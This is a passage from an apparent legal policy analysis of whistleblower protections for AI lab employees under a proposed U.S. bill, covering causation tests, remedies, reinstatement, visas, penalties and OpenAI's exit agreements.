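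The board also explained that this doesn't make the employer's defence redundant, because the defence concerns what would have happened without the report, not whether the report played any part in what did happen. A railroad might have had a sound reason to discipline a conductor and still not have dismissed him for that reason alone.

*Palmer* helps employers by letting them win without clear and convincing evidence if their explanation leaves the judge doubting that the report played any part in the dismissal. But the board called the required level of causation "extremely low" and told judges not to weigh the report against the employer's other reasons. Even if the report was only a minor reason for the dismissal, that is enough to show causation. The board said its reading covered at least twelve other whistleblower laws with the same burdens of proof.

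The railroad's emails are a good example of the evidence that decides these cases. The assistant superintendent had recommended a 60-day suspension or dismissal. The general manager asked whether Palmer's next disciplinary hearing was tied to an injury, and five minutes after learning that it was, he wrote "Dismiss". Both sides could also compare Palmer with other employees. The railroad had let one employee with fourteen switching mistakes avoid a formal hearing every time, but it had also fired two people who, it said, had records like Palmer's and had reported nothing.

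### *Murray*: no need to prove hostility

Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS, and securities rules required him to certify that his views were his own. In December 2011 and January 2012 he told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant his reports. The supervisor, who had recently given him a strong review, told him to write what the business wanted. The supervisor then recommended removing Murray or moving him to the trading desk, where he would not have to certify his independence. The desk would not take him, and UBS dismissed him in February 2012. ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court declines to revive UBS retaliation lawsuit* (2025) describes the dismissal as part of a reduction in force.

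Murray filed a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint with the Labor Department, which took no action, so he moved the case to federal court after 180 days. A jury found for him, and he was awarded $903,300. In 2022 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, threw out the verdict because the judge had not told the jury that it must find "retaliatory intent".

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in February 2024. According to the official summary in Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the justices took "retaliatory intent" to mean something like animus, or ill will. A worker can use animus to prove that a report contributed to a dismissal, but can also prove it in other ways. An employer that treats someone worse because they reported has discriminated against them, even if it bears them no grudge. Justice Sotomayor's opinion gave the example of an employer that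 thinks a whistleblower would be happier in a job without the same reporting duties.

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, added that a worker must still show an intent to discriminate. The report must be one of the reasons for the punishment. A manager at an AI lab could therefore be retaliating by moving a researcher off the safety team because their warnings upset colleagues, even if the manager likes the researcher.

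### What counts as contributing

The Supreme Court left one of UBS's objections undecided. The trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss Murray. In *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), the Second Circuit held, two to one, that this definition was too broad and threw out the verdict again.

They thought the words "tended to" might let jurors hold UBS liable because whistleblowing often leads to dismissal, even if it had not done so here. They also thought "affect in any way" might cover effects that did not make the dismissal more likely. For example, a company might consult its lawyers before dismissing a whistleblower, so the report would affect how the dismissal happened but not whether it happened. They held that a contributing factor must actually cause or help cause the decision.

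Judge Myrna Pérez dissented, arguing that no reasonable juror would have misunderstood the instruction so badly. Neither side had told the jury that whistleblowing in general gets people fired, or that a change in how UBS dismissed Murray would be enough. She also defended the phrase "in any way" because a report can lead to dismissal indirectly, for example if the employer first moves the worker to a job it is more likely to cut.

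The majority's definition is sensible, but Pérez has the better argument about this jury. The trial judge had repeatedly told jurors that Murray's report had to be a contributing factor in his termination, and the jurors had also found that UBS failed to prove it would have dismissed him anyway.

Murray appealed to the Supreme Court a second time. Anand and colleagues argued that eight other appeals courts and the Labor Department had interpreted the aviation statute using the definition the Second Circuit rejected. UBS's *Brief in Opposition* (2025) replied that a contributing factor must have "a share in bringing about" the punishment, a phrase from the Court's 2024 opinion. On 24 November 2025, the Court declined to hear the case, as SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025) records. That refusal does not endorse either definition, but it left the 2025 ruling in place. Murray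 therefore remained without his verdict more than thirteen years after UBS dismissed him.

The dispute may matter most for workers whose main evidence is timing. In many other circuits, including the Ninth, which covers California, a dismissal soon after a report can be enough to show that the report contributed to it. In a footnote, the Second Circuit majority observed that the civil service law expressly lets workers prove their case through the employer's knowledge and close timing, and called that law's test broader than Sarbanes-Oxley's. Anand and colleagues overstate the decision when they say the court has ruled out relying on timing alone, because the majority did not say that a jury may never infer a cause from timing. Employers in New York will still cite the footnote, so an AI worker there should look for other evidence.

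### A dismissal in a reorganisation

Suppose the AI bill is law. On 2 March, a safety researcher reports to a manager that a new model's safeguards fail against a known jailbreak, and the report qualifies for protection. On 6 April, the manager gives the researcher a poor review. On 1 June, the lab dismisses 12 of the 60 people in its research division, including the researcher.

The dispute will be about causation, because the manager knew about the report and dismissal is an adverse action. The review probably is one too, especially if it reduced the researcher's bonus, since the Administrative Review Board has held that an action against an airline worker need only be more than trivial to count as adverse.

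The lab says it needed to save money and dismissed everyone who scored below 3.0 out of 5. The researcher scored 3.6 in October but only 2.4 the following April. Even if the reorganisation was genuine, the researcher can still win if the report led to the lower score and that score led to the dismissal.

The executive who approved the list had never heard of the report, but that may not help the lab. The jury in *Murray* asked whether "UBS" meant only the person who made the final decision or also people who had contributed to it, including someone who thought "I'm not fighting for him". The trial judge told the jurors to consider whether anyone who knew of Murray's report had affected the decision because of the report. The Second Circuit objected to the word "affect", but not to looking beyond the final decision-maker. So the manager's reasons for the low score matter, even if the executive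 applied the cut-off honestly.

Dated drafts of the review would be the most useful documents. If a draft from February already gave the researcher 2.4 for missed deadlines, the report in March can't explain the score. Both sides would also need:

- earlier versions of the dismissal list, and any messages about changing the cut-off;
- the scores of colleagues who missed similar deadlines but reported nothing;
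- the names of anyone who scored below 3.0 and kept their job;
- messages about the researcher among the manager, human resources and the executives;
- advertisements for similar jobs after the reorganisation.

Depending on what these documents show, the result could be the same under both tests or different.

| What the documents show | But-for test | Aviation procedure |
|---|---|---|
| The lab decided in February to close the researcher's whole project | Lab wins | Lab wins, because the report played no part |
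| The manager deducted 0.3 for being "alarmist", but well-documented missed deadlines would have put the score at 2.7 anyway | Lab wins | Lab probably wins on its defence |
| The manager marked the researcher down for both reasons, and a fair score would have been somewhere between 2.7 and 3.1 | Lab probably wins | Researcher probably wins |
| The researcher met every deadline, and the manager wrote that the report had embarrassed the team | Researcher wins | Researcher wins |

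In the third row, nobody can say with confidence whether a fair review would have saved the researcher's job. Because of that uncertainty, the researcher loses under the but-for test and the lab loses under the aviation procedure. The aviation procedure's result is fair, since the lab wrote the review and could have left the report out of it.

The Second Circuit's definition would rarely change these results. It could matter if the only mention of the report were a note from human resources asking a lawyer to check the dismissal because the researcher had "raised safety concerns". A jury elsewhere might decide that the report had affected the decision, but in New York the researcher would have to show that the report made the dismissal more likely. The lab could well win in either place by arguing that the lawyer's check changed nothing.

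### California's 90-day presumption

California's SB 497 creates a rebuttable presumption of retaliation when an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of a report. California already used the contributing-factor test and the clear-and-convincing defence for claims under section 1102.5, so the presumption mainly helps workers show that the report contributed to the punishment.

The practical effect of SB 497's presumption of retaliation is probably modest. Close timing was already good evidence, and almost every employer will offer some other reason for a dismissal. SB 497 does not specify how much evidence an employer needs to rebut the presumption. The presumption is most useful early in a case, before the worker has seen the company's messages.

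The fixed period is also easy to miss or avoid. In the reorganisation case, the review came 35 days after the report and the dismissal came 91 days after it. California would presume that the review was retaliatory, but not that the dismissal was. The researcher could still argue that the review led to the dismissal. An employer could also wait until the period ends before acting. At a company that reviews staff twice a year, the first review after a report may come months later.

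Many reports about AI may not qualify for the presumption. SB 497 put the presumption in section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which applies to section 1102.5 because it cross-references the chapter containing that section. SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic danger is in a separate chapter, which the cross-reference does not mention. A covered employee who reports a danger that breaks no law would therefore probably have to prove causation without the presumption.

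Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add a rebuttable 90-day presumption to the AI bill. The presumption would help workers in the Second Circuit most, because the majority's footnote makes relying on timing riskier there. The amendment should state that the presumption concerns whether the report contributed to the employer's action, and that the employer must rebut it by a preponderance of the evidence. Otherwise, courts might let an employer defeat it merely by naming another reason.

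The civil service law has a better model. A federal employee can prove that a report contributed to the action against them by showing that the responsible official knew of the report and acted soon enough afterwards for a reasonable person to infer a connection. The rule sets no fixed number of days, and the board that hears these cases has accepted gaps of more than a year. It would cover the dismissal on day 91, and the lab could still argue in its defence that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway.

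### Reporting to avoid dismissal

Employers worry that a worker who expects to lose their job for legitimate reasons will make a safety report first, so that the dismissal looks like retaliation. A 90-day presumption makes this more tempting, because if an engineer reported a danger the day before a planned dismissal, the dismissal would automatically be presumed retaliatory. UBS and its supporters raised the related concern in the Supreme Court that employers would be liable for legitimate decisions if workers did not have to prove retaliatory intent.

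The Court answered that the employer's defence prevents this. If the employer would also have dismissed an otherwise identical employee who made no report, the whistleblower gets nothing. The Administrative Review Board wrote in *Palmer* that the law treats a whistleblower "the same as, not better than" other employees. Courts also give little weight to timing when an employer goes ahead with something it was already planning. In 2001 the Supreme Court rejected a school district employee's retaliation claim partly because her supervisor had been considering her transfer before learning of her lawsuit.

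A worker who reports for selfish reasons is still protected if they sincerely and reasonably believe what they report. This rule is sensible because an engineer trying to save their job may still be right that a model is dangerous. Someone who invents a danger has no such belief and therefore no claim.

The defence can fail even for a lab that would have dismissed an engineer anyway, if its managers discussed the poor work only in meetings and wrote nothing down. Congress set a high standard of proof, accepting the risk of some wrong verdicts against employers to protect more whistleblowers. That risk is particularly high for AI companies that reorganise often and review staff informally. They can reduce it by recording performance problems as they arise and applying the same standards to everyone. Starting a file on an engineer the week after a safety report would probably make the lab's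 position worse.

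## What a successful complainant receives

Under the AI whistleblower bill before the U.S. Congress, a worker who proves retaliation would be entitled to their job back, twice their lost pay and compensation for other losses. The Labor Department or a court could also order "any other appropriate remedy". The bill contains no fines or criminal penalties.

Reinstatement must come with the seniority the worker would have had without the retaliation. At an AI lab, seniority can also affect how many shares an employee owns, because shares usually vest, meaning that employees earn them by staying for a set period. An engineer reinstated after two years could argue that their shares should have kept vesting while they were away. Reinstatement does little for a contractor whose project has ended, or for a former employee whom the lab blacklisted after they left.

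Compensatory damages usually cover emotional distress, harm to reputation and expenses such as moving house. The bill also makes the employer pay the worker's litigation costs, expert witnesses and reasonable lawyers' fees, which can exceed the lost pay. One example is *Erickson v. Biogen*, a case under the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government. The employee had lost about $390,000, and her lawyers, according to the National Law Review, spent 1,681 hours on the case and asked for $637,290.

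| Remedy | AIR21 | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank | AI whistleblower bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinstatement | Former job, with its terms and privileges | With the seniority the worker would have had | Same as Sarbanes-Oxley | Same as Sarbanes-Oxley |
| Back pay | Single | Single, with interest | Double, with interest | Double, with interest |
| Other losses | Compensatory damages | Special damages, and whatever else makes the worker whole | None listed | Compensatory damages and any other appropriate remedy |
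| Legal costs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bill combines Dodd-Frank's double back pay with the wider damages of the other two laws, so as written it is the most generous of the four.

### Two years without work

Gitau and colleagues put the median pay of an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. If a lab dismisses an engineer on that pay, half of it in equity, and the engineer finds no work for two years, the engineer loses $1,114,000, of which $557,000 is cash and $557,000 is equity. The award depends on how the court treats the equity.

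| Treatment of equity | Calculation | Award before interest |
|---|---|---|
| It does not count | 2 × $557,000 | $1,114,000 |
| It counts once, as compensatory damages | 2 × $557,000 + $557,000 | $1,671,000 |
| It counts as back pay | 2 × $1,114,000 | $2,228,000 |

If only cash counts, doubling the back pay merely replaces what this engineer lost.

The pay figures are rough. Employees reported their own pay to levels.fyi, a salary website, and the link Gitau and colleagues give leads to figures for research scientists, a narrower group than engineers. Their claim that a remedy without equity would cover only 20–30% of the economic harm doesn't fit these figures. If equity makes up 44–57% of pay, twice the cash portion is 86–112% of total pay. The claim might be right for someone who forfeits a large grant of shares that has multiplied in value, but they don't show that calculation.

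Courts usually subtract from back pay what the worker earned elsewhere, but they disagree about whether to do so before or after doubling it. If equity counted as back pay and the engineer had earned $300,000 from temporary work, deducting first would give $1,628,000 and doubling first would give $1,928,000. The court in *Miniex v. Houston Housing Authority et al*, a False Claims Act case, deducted first. The National Law Review reports that the judge in *Mooney v. Americare*, a case under the same law, doubled first. The AI bill doubles the back pay "otherwise owed", which favours deducting first, because an employer normally owes only what remains after the deduction.

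The bill also leaves unclear whether interest runs on the doubled amount. The judge in *Erickson* allowed it only on the actual loss.

### Does unvested equity count?

Vested shares normally belong to the employee, although some exit contracts have put them at risk. The dispute is about shares that would have vested if the lab had not dismissed the engineer, and the bill doesn't mention these.

A Plaintiff Magazine article for employees' lawyers (2021), cited by Gitau and colleagues, argues that courts have recognised a right to unvested options for decades. It compares the options to future salary, which also depends on keeping the job and which courts routinely award. But the article concedes "a dearth of authoritative case law", and some courts have refused to award lost equity because its value was too speculative.

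Gitau and colleagues also cite the California Court of Appeal's *Gautam Shah v. Skillz Inc* (2024), which held that stock options are not "wages" under the state's Labor Code. Skillz, a mobile gaming company, dismissed Shah in 2018 after he forwarded a confidential report to his personal email. The company called this theft and cancelled his vested options. A jury found that the accusation was a pretext.

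Skillz listed its shares in December 2020. The company's expert valued the lost options at $41,032 on the date of Shah's dismissal, while Shah's expert valued them at about $11.5 million based on the share price after the listing. The court valued them at $6,694,000, using an average share price from the period after employees could sell. Because options were not wages, Shah lost his separate retaliation claims, which could have brought him punitive damages and legal fees.

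The case is weaker evidence against recovering equity than it first appears. Shah recovered millions for breach of contract, his options had already vested, and the court was not interpreting a federal back-pay law. The court also distinguished options from restricted stock, which the California Supreme Court had treated as wages in 2009. Some OpenAI employees hold restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that the employee does not have to buy. A court could reasonably treat those more like restricted stock than options.

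Gitau and colleagues would add "equity or equity-like compensation" to the bill's definition of back pay. That would settle whether equity counts, but not the date used to value it. If the engineer's shares had doubled in price by the time of judgment, valuing them then would raise the award from $2,228,000 to $3,342,000. If the lab is private, its shares have no public price, and the two sides could argue about the valuation for months.

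A simpler rule would double only the cash and make the lab hand over the missing shares once. Plaintiff Magazine notes that courts can already order a company to provide stock when the stock's value is hard to establish. The engineer would get any rise in the share price without a court having to estimate it, and the lab would not pay twice for a gain that came from the market.

### When the worker cannot go back

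When the relationship is too damaged for reinstatement, a judge may instead award front pay, which replaces future earnings. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) Whistleblower Digest* describes how Washington Mutual Bank dismissed an employee named Hagman and later offered to take her back. She would still have had to deal with a manager who had threatened her, and she refused. In 2006 an administrative law judge held that her refusal was reasonable. The judge assumed that her career would take ten years to recover and awarded her $642,941 for lost earnings and benefits.

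Friction between a worker and an employer is rarely enough on its own to avoid reinstatement, and a worker who asks for front pay (compensation for future lost earnings) needs evidence to support the request. In 2013 a federal judge denied front pay to a finance chief who requested five years' worth without showing what she could have earned elsewhere.

Front pay is probably the best remedy for an engineer whom other labs will no longer hire. If the engineer's next job pays $350,000, the loss is $207,000 a year, or about $2 million over ten years before any discount for early payment. The bill would not double this sum. The engineer would have to show that the dismissal or blacklisting caused the loss, which is difficult when a few companies do most of the hiring and none of them explains a rejection. The bill forbids blacklisting but doesn't mention refusing to hire, so a rival lab that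 turns away a known whistleblower might not violate it.

### Reinstatement before the hearing

OSHA's preliminary order of reinstatement takes effect before any hearing, even if the company objects. It could spare a researcher years without a salary, but companies have refused to comply, and courts have rarely forced them to.

The difficulty comes from the aviation statute's wording, which allows lawsuits to enforce an order "issued under paragraph (3)", the paragraph on final orders. OSHA issues preliminary orders under paragraph (2), although they grant the relief that paragraph (3) lists.

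The first appeals court decision on this was the Second Circuit's *Bechtel v. Competitive Technologies, Inc.* (2006). The company had dismissed John Scott Bechtel, a vice president, in June 2003 after he questioned its financial reporting. The Labor Department ordered reinstatement in February 2005, the company refused, and a district judge ordered it to comply. The Second Circuit threw out the judge's order two to one, but the judges in the majority gave different reasons.

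Judge Dennis Jacobs held that courts have no power to enforce preliminary orders, noting that Congress had expressly granted that power in a law protecting truck drivers. He also thought reasonable cause too tentative a basis for enforcement, and warned that a worker might be reinstated and dismissed again with each new decision. Judge Pierre Leval did not decide whether courts have the power, but voted against Bechtel because the department had not told the company enough about the evidence for it to defend itself fairly. He remarked that the statute "does not make complete sense" on any reading. Judge Chester Straub dissented, arguing that Congress wanted immediate reinstatement.

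In 2010 a district judge in Tennessee followed Straub and ordered a bank to reinstate its chief financial officer, George Fort. The Sixth Circuit put the reinstatement on hold, as Whistleblower Network News' *Sixth Circuit stays Goerge Fort’s reinstatement, without considering the public interest* (2010) reported. According to the National Law Review's *Sixth Circuit Skirts Jurisdictional Issue in Denying Reinstatement to Alleged SOX Whistleblower* (2010), the court decided that taking Fort back would harm the bank more than waiting would harm him. It did not decide whether courts can enforce such orders.

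The longest defiance of a reinstatement order was Exxon's, in the Third Circuit case *Lindsey Gulden v. Exxon Mobil Corp* (2024). Gulden and Damian Burch, scientists at Exxon, had objected internally that the company was overvaluing its oil and gas production by about $20 billion. Exxon dismissed them in late 2020, and they complained to the Labor Department in February 2021. OSHA's investigation was supposed to take 60 days but took 20 months. OSHA then ordered Exxon to reinstate them and, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, to pay more than $800,000 in back wages, interest and damages.

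Exxon ignored the reinstatement order for over 600 days. In June 2024, still without a final decision, Gulden and Burch moved their case to federal court. The Labor Department then closed its case, and the Third Circuit held that this ended the preliminary order, leaving nothing to enforce. The dissenting judge disagreed but would have held that courts cannot enforce preliminary orders anyway. A researcher reinstated under such an order could therefore lose the job again by moving to court for a faster final decision.

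None of these three appeals courts enforced reinstatement. Jacobs's reading fits the text better, but it lets an employer ignore a reinstatement order even though Congress said an objection could not suspend it. His worry about tentative findings is also fair. The lawyer Fullerton reports that Bechtel finally lost on the merits in 2013, almost ten years after his dismissal. Enforcing reinstatement would have made the company employ him for years on a claim that failed.

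The AI bill would have the same gap and might widen it. It adopts the aviation procedure "except as provided" in its own list of remedies, which is for workers who have prevailed. A lab could argue that nobody prevails at the preliminary stage, so OSHA cannot order early reinstatement. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Supplemental Coalition Amicus Brief Gulden v. Exxon Mobil Corp* (2024) makes the related argument that Sarbanes-Oxley does not import AIR21's remedies. The researcher could reply that preliminary orders are part of the procedure, which the bill does adopt.

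Congress could end the uncertainty by saying in the bill that courts may enforce preliminary orders, as it did in the law protecting truck drivers. Congress rewrote the aviation law's enforcement paragraph in 2024 but kept the reference to paragraph (3).

### Injunctions

Gitau and colleagues propose a different way to provide early relief. They would copy a California law that lets the state's Labor Commissioner ask a court for a temporary injunction if the commissioner finds reasonable cause to believe an employer has broken the law. They also cite the federal Mine Act, which lets miners return to work while their cases continue.

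An employer that ignored a judge's injunction would risk contempt of court. But the judge would probably weigh the harm to each side, and Fort lost on that question. A lab could argue that returning a distrusted researcher to systems holding its model weights would risk a theft that no later ruling could undo. California partly addresses this problem by requiring judges to consider the chilling effect on other employees. A federal version should include the same requirement and let judges order paid leave with continued vesting when the concern is access to the lab's systems. It should also let workers apply for an injunction themselves, since the Labor Department may not take up every case.

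### Visas

Many AI researchers work in the United States on visas that depend on their employer, most commonly the H-1B. After a dismissal, an H-1B worker usually has at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave. That is shorter than the 90 days a worker has to complain to OSHA, and far shorter than the 20 months OSHA took in the Exxon case. A researcher who wins double back pay may receive it long after leaving the country.

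Gitau and colleagues propose that withdrawing or failing to renew a worker's visa petition because of a protected report should count as retaliation. If the worker credibly showed that this had put their immigration status at risk, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to grant them permission to work and a stay of removal for up to two years, renewable while the complaint was pending. Gitau and colleagues describe the POWER Act as direct precedent, but that bill has not become law.

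Someone about to lose a job for poor work could file a complaint to stay in the country. Requiring documents that show the report and the employer's response would deter the weakest claims, though not all. Employers must notify the immigration authorities when an H-1B worker's job ends, so under the draft a lab could say that it withdrew the petition because of the dismissal, not the report. The protection should therefore apply whenever the dismissal itself appears retaliatory. The department also needs a deadline for its decision, because a worker with 60 days cannot wait six months for permission to stay.

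### Fines of up to 1% of revenue

Even the largest award in the engineer's case, $2,228,000, is less than 0.05% of a company's annual revenue if that revenue is $5 billion. Gitau and colleagues therefore want the Labor Department to be able to fine organisations up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for each violation, and individuals up to $10,000. The maximum fine for the $5 billion company would be $50 million per violation.

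A fine would deter large companies better than back pay does, but this cap is very high for some employers. Alphabet's revenue was about $350 billion in 2024, so it could be fined $3.5 billion for retaliating against one employee. The bill covers every industry, and the proposal has no criteria for setting a fine below the maximum. Congress could require the department to consider how serious the retaliation was, whether the employer had retaliated before, and whether it defied a reinstatement order.

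The proposal might also face a constitutional challenge because it would let the department impose fines after its own hearing, without a jury. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not do this for securities fraud. Fines for retaliation might instead fall under an older decision that allows OSHA to fine employers for unsafe workplaces without a jury. Congress could avoid the dispute by making the department seek the fines in federal court.

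### Criminal penalties

Sarbanes-Oxley made it a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to retaliate against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. The provision does not cover reports to Congress, as Gitau and colleagues point out. They say it also excludes reports to an attorney general, but the federal Attorney General supervises prosecutions and should qualify as a law enforcement officer. The larger gap for AI workers is that the provision does not protect reports of dangers that break no law.

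The proposal would make knowing, wilful retaliation a misdemeanour punishable by up to a year in prison. The maximum would rise to five years if the retaliation involved force or the threat of it, or if the worker had reported a substantial and specific danger. Protecting such reports is a central purpose of the bill, so the higher maximum would apply to many ordinary dismissals. California already treats retaliation under its general whistleblower law as a misdemeanour.

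The case for prison is that a company can absorb damages, while a manager who faces jail has a personal reason to refuse an order to retaliate. Gitau and colleagues expect the threat to work mainly as a deterrent, with few prosecutions. But a prosecutor would have to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt, and managers rarely leave written evidence that they are punishing a whistleblower. The threat could also make the worker's case harder, because managers who fear prosecution can refuse to testify about why they dismissed the worker.

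## Confidentiality agreements, arbitration clauses and exit contracts

The remedies in the AI whistleblower bill help only people who report something, and a contract can deter workers from reporting. AI companies usually have staff sign a confidentiality agreement when they join. Some have also asked departing staff to make further promises, and OpenAI's exit agreement did more than any other document to start the campaign for an AI whistleblower law.

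### What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

From at least 2017, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong agreement. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the online forum LessWrong, quotes its main terms. Former staff could not make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about the company in a way reasonably calculated to harm its reputation. They also had to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever". Anyone who broke these promises was liable for any damages OpenAI suffered.

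The post interprets another clause, against interfering with OpenAI's business relationships, as a ban on doing anything that might hurt the company financially. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who later signed the "Right to Warn" letter, argued that the clause only prohibited stealing those relationships. The post now includes his objection and concedes that he might be right.

Departing employees signed the exit agreements because OpenAI threatened their equity, which often made up most of their expected pay. The equity provision dated from 2019, according to the second of two reports on the agreements that Kelsey Piper published in Vox in May 2024. OpenAI told one employee by letter that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity, and some people had only seven days to accept the exit papers.

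Daniel Kokotajlo, who had spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. He wrote on LessWrong that the equity he expected to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets estimated the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. He wanted to remain free to criticise the company, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still limited what he could say.

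### The reversal

Signers could not reveal that the agreement existed, so someone who had not signed had to draw attention to it. Piper's first report appeared on 17 May, and OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Altman's apology, in which he said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision.

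Vox then reported that OpenAI's senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on the provision. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to its rival Anthropic, later accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew. Markov made the accusation in a court declaration supporting Elon Musk in a lawsuit against the company, Fortune (2025) reported.

On 23 May 2024 OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It also released most of them from the ban on criticising the company, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The exceptions were people whose agreements also stopped OpenAI from criticising them.

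*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, questioned whether the release had reached everyone. It counted more than 500 people who might have signed and only five who had publicly reported being free. Piper disagreed in the comments. She had interviewed about half a dozen former employees before the release, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had freed them, though some people who left before 2019 had to ask. Another former employee said one reason for the silence was that the release email lifted the ban on criticism but not the duty to keep the agreement secret. That person had asked the company's permission before mentioning it. Piper's evidence is stronger, since few people announce such things even when they can.

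### The complaint to the SEC

A complaint that OpenAI whistleblowers had filed with the SEC became public in July 2024. In a letter to the SEC's chairman, described in ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, they asked the agency to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage reports to regulators. They alleged that OpenAI had required staff to give up SEC whistleblower awards and to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.

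Five senators, including Brian Schatz of Hawaii, also questioned OpenAI, which promised them that it would not enforce the non-disparagement agreements, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). On 1 August, Grassley (2024) asked Altman whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023, and how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities. Any such request would have supported the whistleblowers' complaint. A spokesperson responded that OpenAI's policy protected reports to any government agency, Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) reported.

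Neither the SEC nor OpenAI has announced any enforcement action over the complaint, and the visible changes have come from the companies. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, and the January version (OpenAI, 2026) lists the SEC and California's Attorney General among the agencies to which staff may report. Anthropic had used similar terms in its severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that the company had been removing those terms since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones.

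AIWI cites a January 2026 index by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. Only Anthropic received full marks for stating that its agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. Meta and xAI scored zero because they had disclosed no such protection.

### Criticism and confidential information

A non-disparagement clause bans criticism, even if the criticism is true and based on public facts. OpenAI dropped this ban for most people but kept the duty of confidentiality, which bans them from sharing what they learned at work, even if it is flattering.

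Confidentiality agreements usually restrain safety researchers more than bans on disparagement do. A former OpenAI employee who went on to METR, an organisation that tests AI models, made this point in reply to the LessWrong post. Criticism based on anything seen inside the company would already breach the confidentiality agreement, so the ban on disparagement mattered only for criticism based on public information. The former employee had never worried about the financial penalties, but had felt bound by wanting to be someone labs could trust with secrets.

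Companies can usually enforce confidentiality against people who take information to the press or to private groups. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Charlie Bullock, quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), knows of no law that protects such sharing and thinks the law probably shouldn't. Nobody has yet made public what the researchers shared or with whom, so it is too early to judge whether the dismissals were fair.

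### Trade-secret immunity

Reports to the government have more protection, because the Defend Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1833(b)) lets people tell officials a trade secret in confidence to report suspected lawbreaking. The immunity also covers disclosures to a lawyer and applies under federal and state trade secret law. A worker who sues over retaliation for such a report may also give the secret to their lawyer and use it in court papers filed under seal.

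Employers must mention this immunity in any contract with an employee or contractor that governs confidential information, or refer to a policy that does. An employer that does neither can still sue the worker under the federal act for taking a trade secret, but it cannot recover legal fees or the extra damages available for wilful misappropriation.

The immunity does not cover disclosures about dangers that break no law. It also applies only to liability under trade secret law, so a company might sue for breach of contract instead. The worker may also have to prove that the immunity applies. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. He said he was reporting suspected lawbreaking, but a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case at the outset because the court did not yet know what the documents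 contained or how he planned to use them.

### When courts refuse to enforce a promise

A worker sued for breach of contract can argue that enforcing the contract would harm the public. Courts weigh that harm against the company's interest in having the contract honored. In *EEOC v. Astra USA* (1996), the First Circuit upheld an order that stopped a drug company from enforcing settlement terms that barred employees from helping the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission investigate sexual harassment there.

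But public policy does not excuse indiscriminate copying. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), an employee preparing a fraud case copied nearly 11 gigabytes of company files, and the Ninth Circuit let the company enforce its confidentiality agreement against her. The court said that even if it recognised an exception for whistleblowers, she would have to explain why she needed the particular documents she took. An AI researcher is therefore much safer sending an agency one set of test results than a whole project folder.

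California supplements this balancing with statutes that prohibit some restrictions on reporting. Section 1102.5 forbids employers from adopting any rule or policy that prevents employees from reporting suspected lawbreaking to the government. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from entering into contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting catastrophic dangers. A company can violate either law by adopting such a policy or signing such a contract, even if no one has tried to report anything.

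### The bill's ban on waivers

The U.S. Congress's AI whistleblower bill takes a narrower approach. The rights and remedies it creates "may not be waived or altered by any contract". Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*, written for employers, warns that this ban would override non-disclosure agreements. Bullock and Arnold think it clearly resolves the problem of such agreements.

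Under the bill, a lab that fired a researcher for sending test results to a senator could not use the researcher's confidentiality agreement as a defense. If the lab sued a researcher who had already left, the researcher could argue that the lawsuit was retaliation, because the bill forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment". That argument is reasonable, but the bill would be clearer if it listed lawsuits and canceling equity as forms of retaliation.

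The ban would not have helped Kokotajlo. OpenAI threatened his equity because he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it in public, and the bill protects people only from punishment for reporting. If he had signed, the bill would have let him report to the government, Congress or a manager, but OpenAI could still have tried to enforce the promise.

The wording could also make it harder for workers to settle. Read literally, "any contract" would include a settlement in which a dismissed researcher drops the claim in exchange for money, and no company would pay for a release it could not rely on. Courts have often read similar language as protecting only future claims. That reading would allow settlements, but it might also let a lab end a retaliation claim through severance papers that the researcher had seven days to sign. Congress could avoid both problems by allowing releases of past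 claims only after the worker has had a few weeks to decide and a chance to see a lawyer.

### Arbitration

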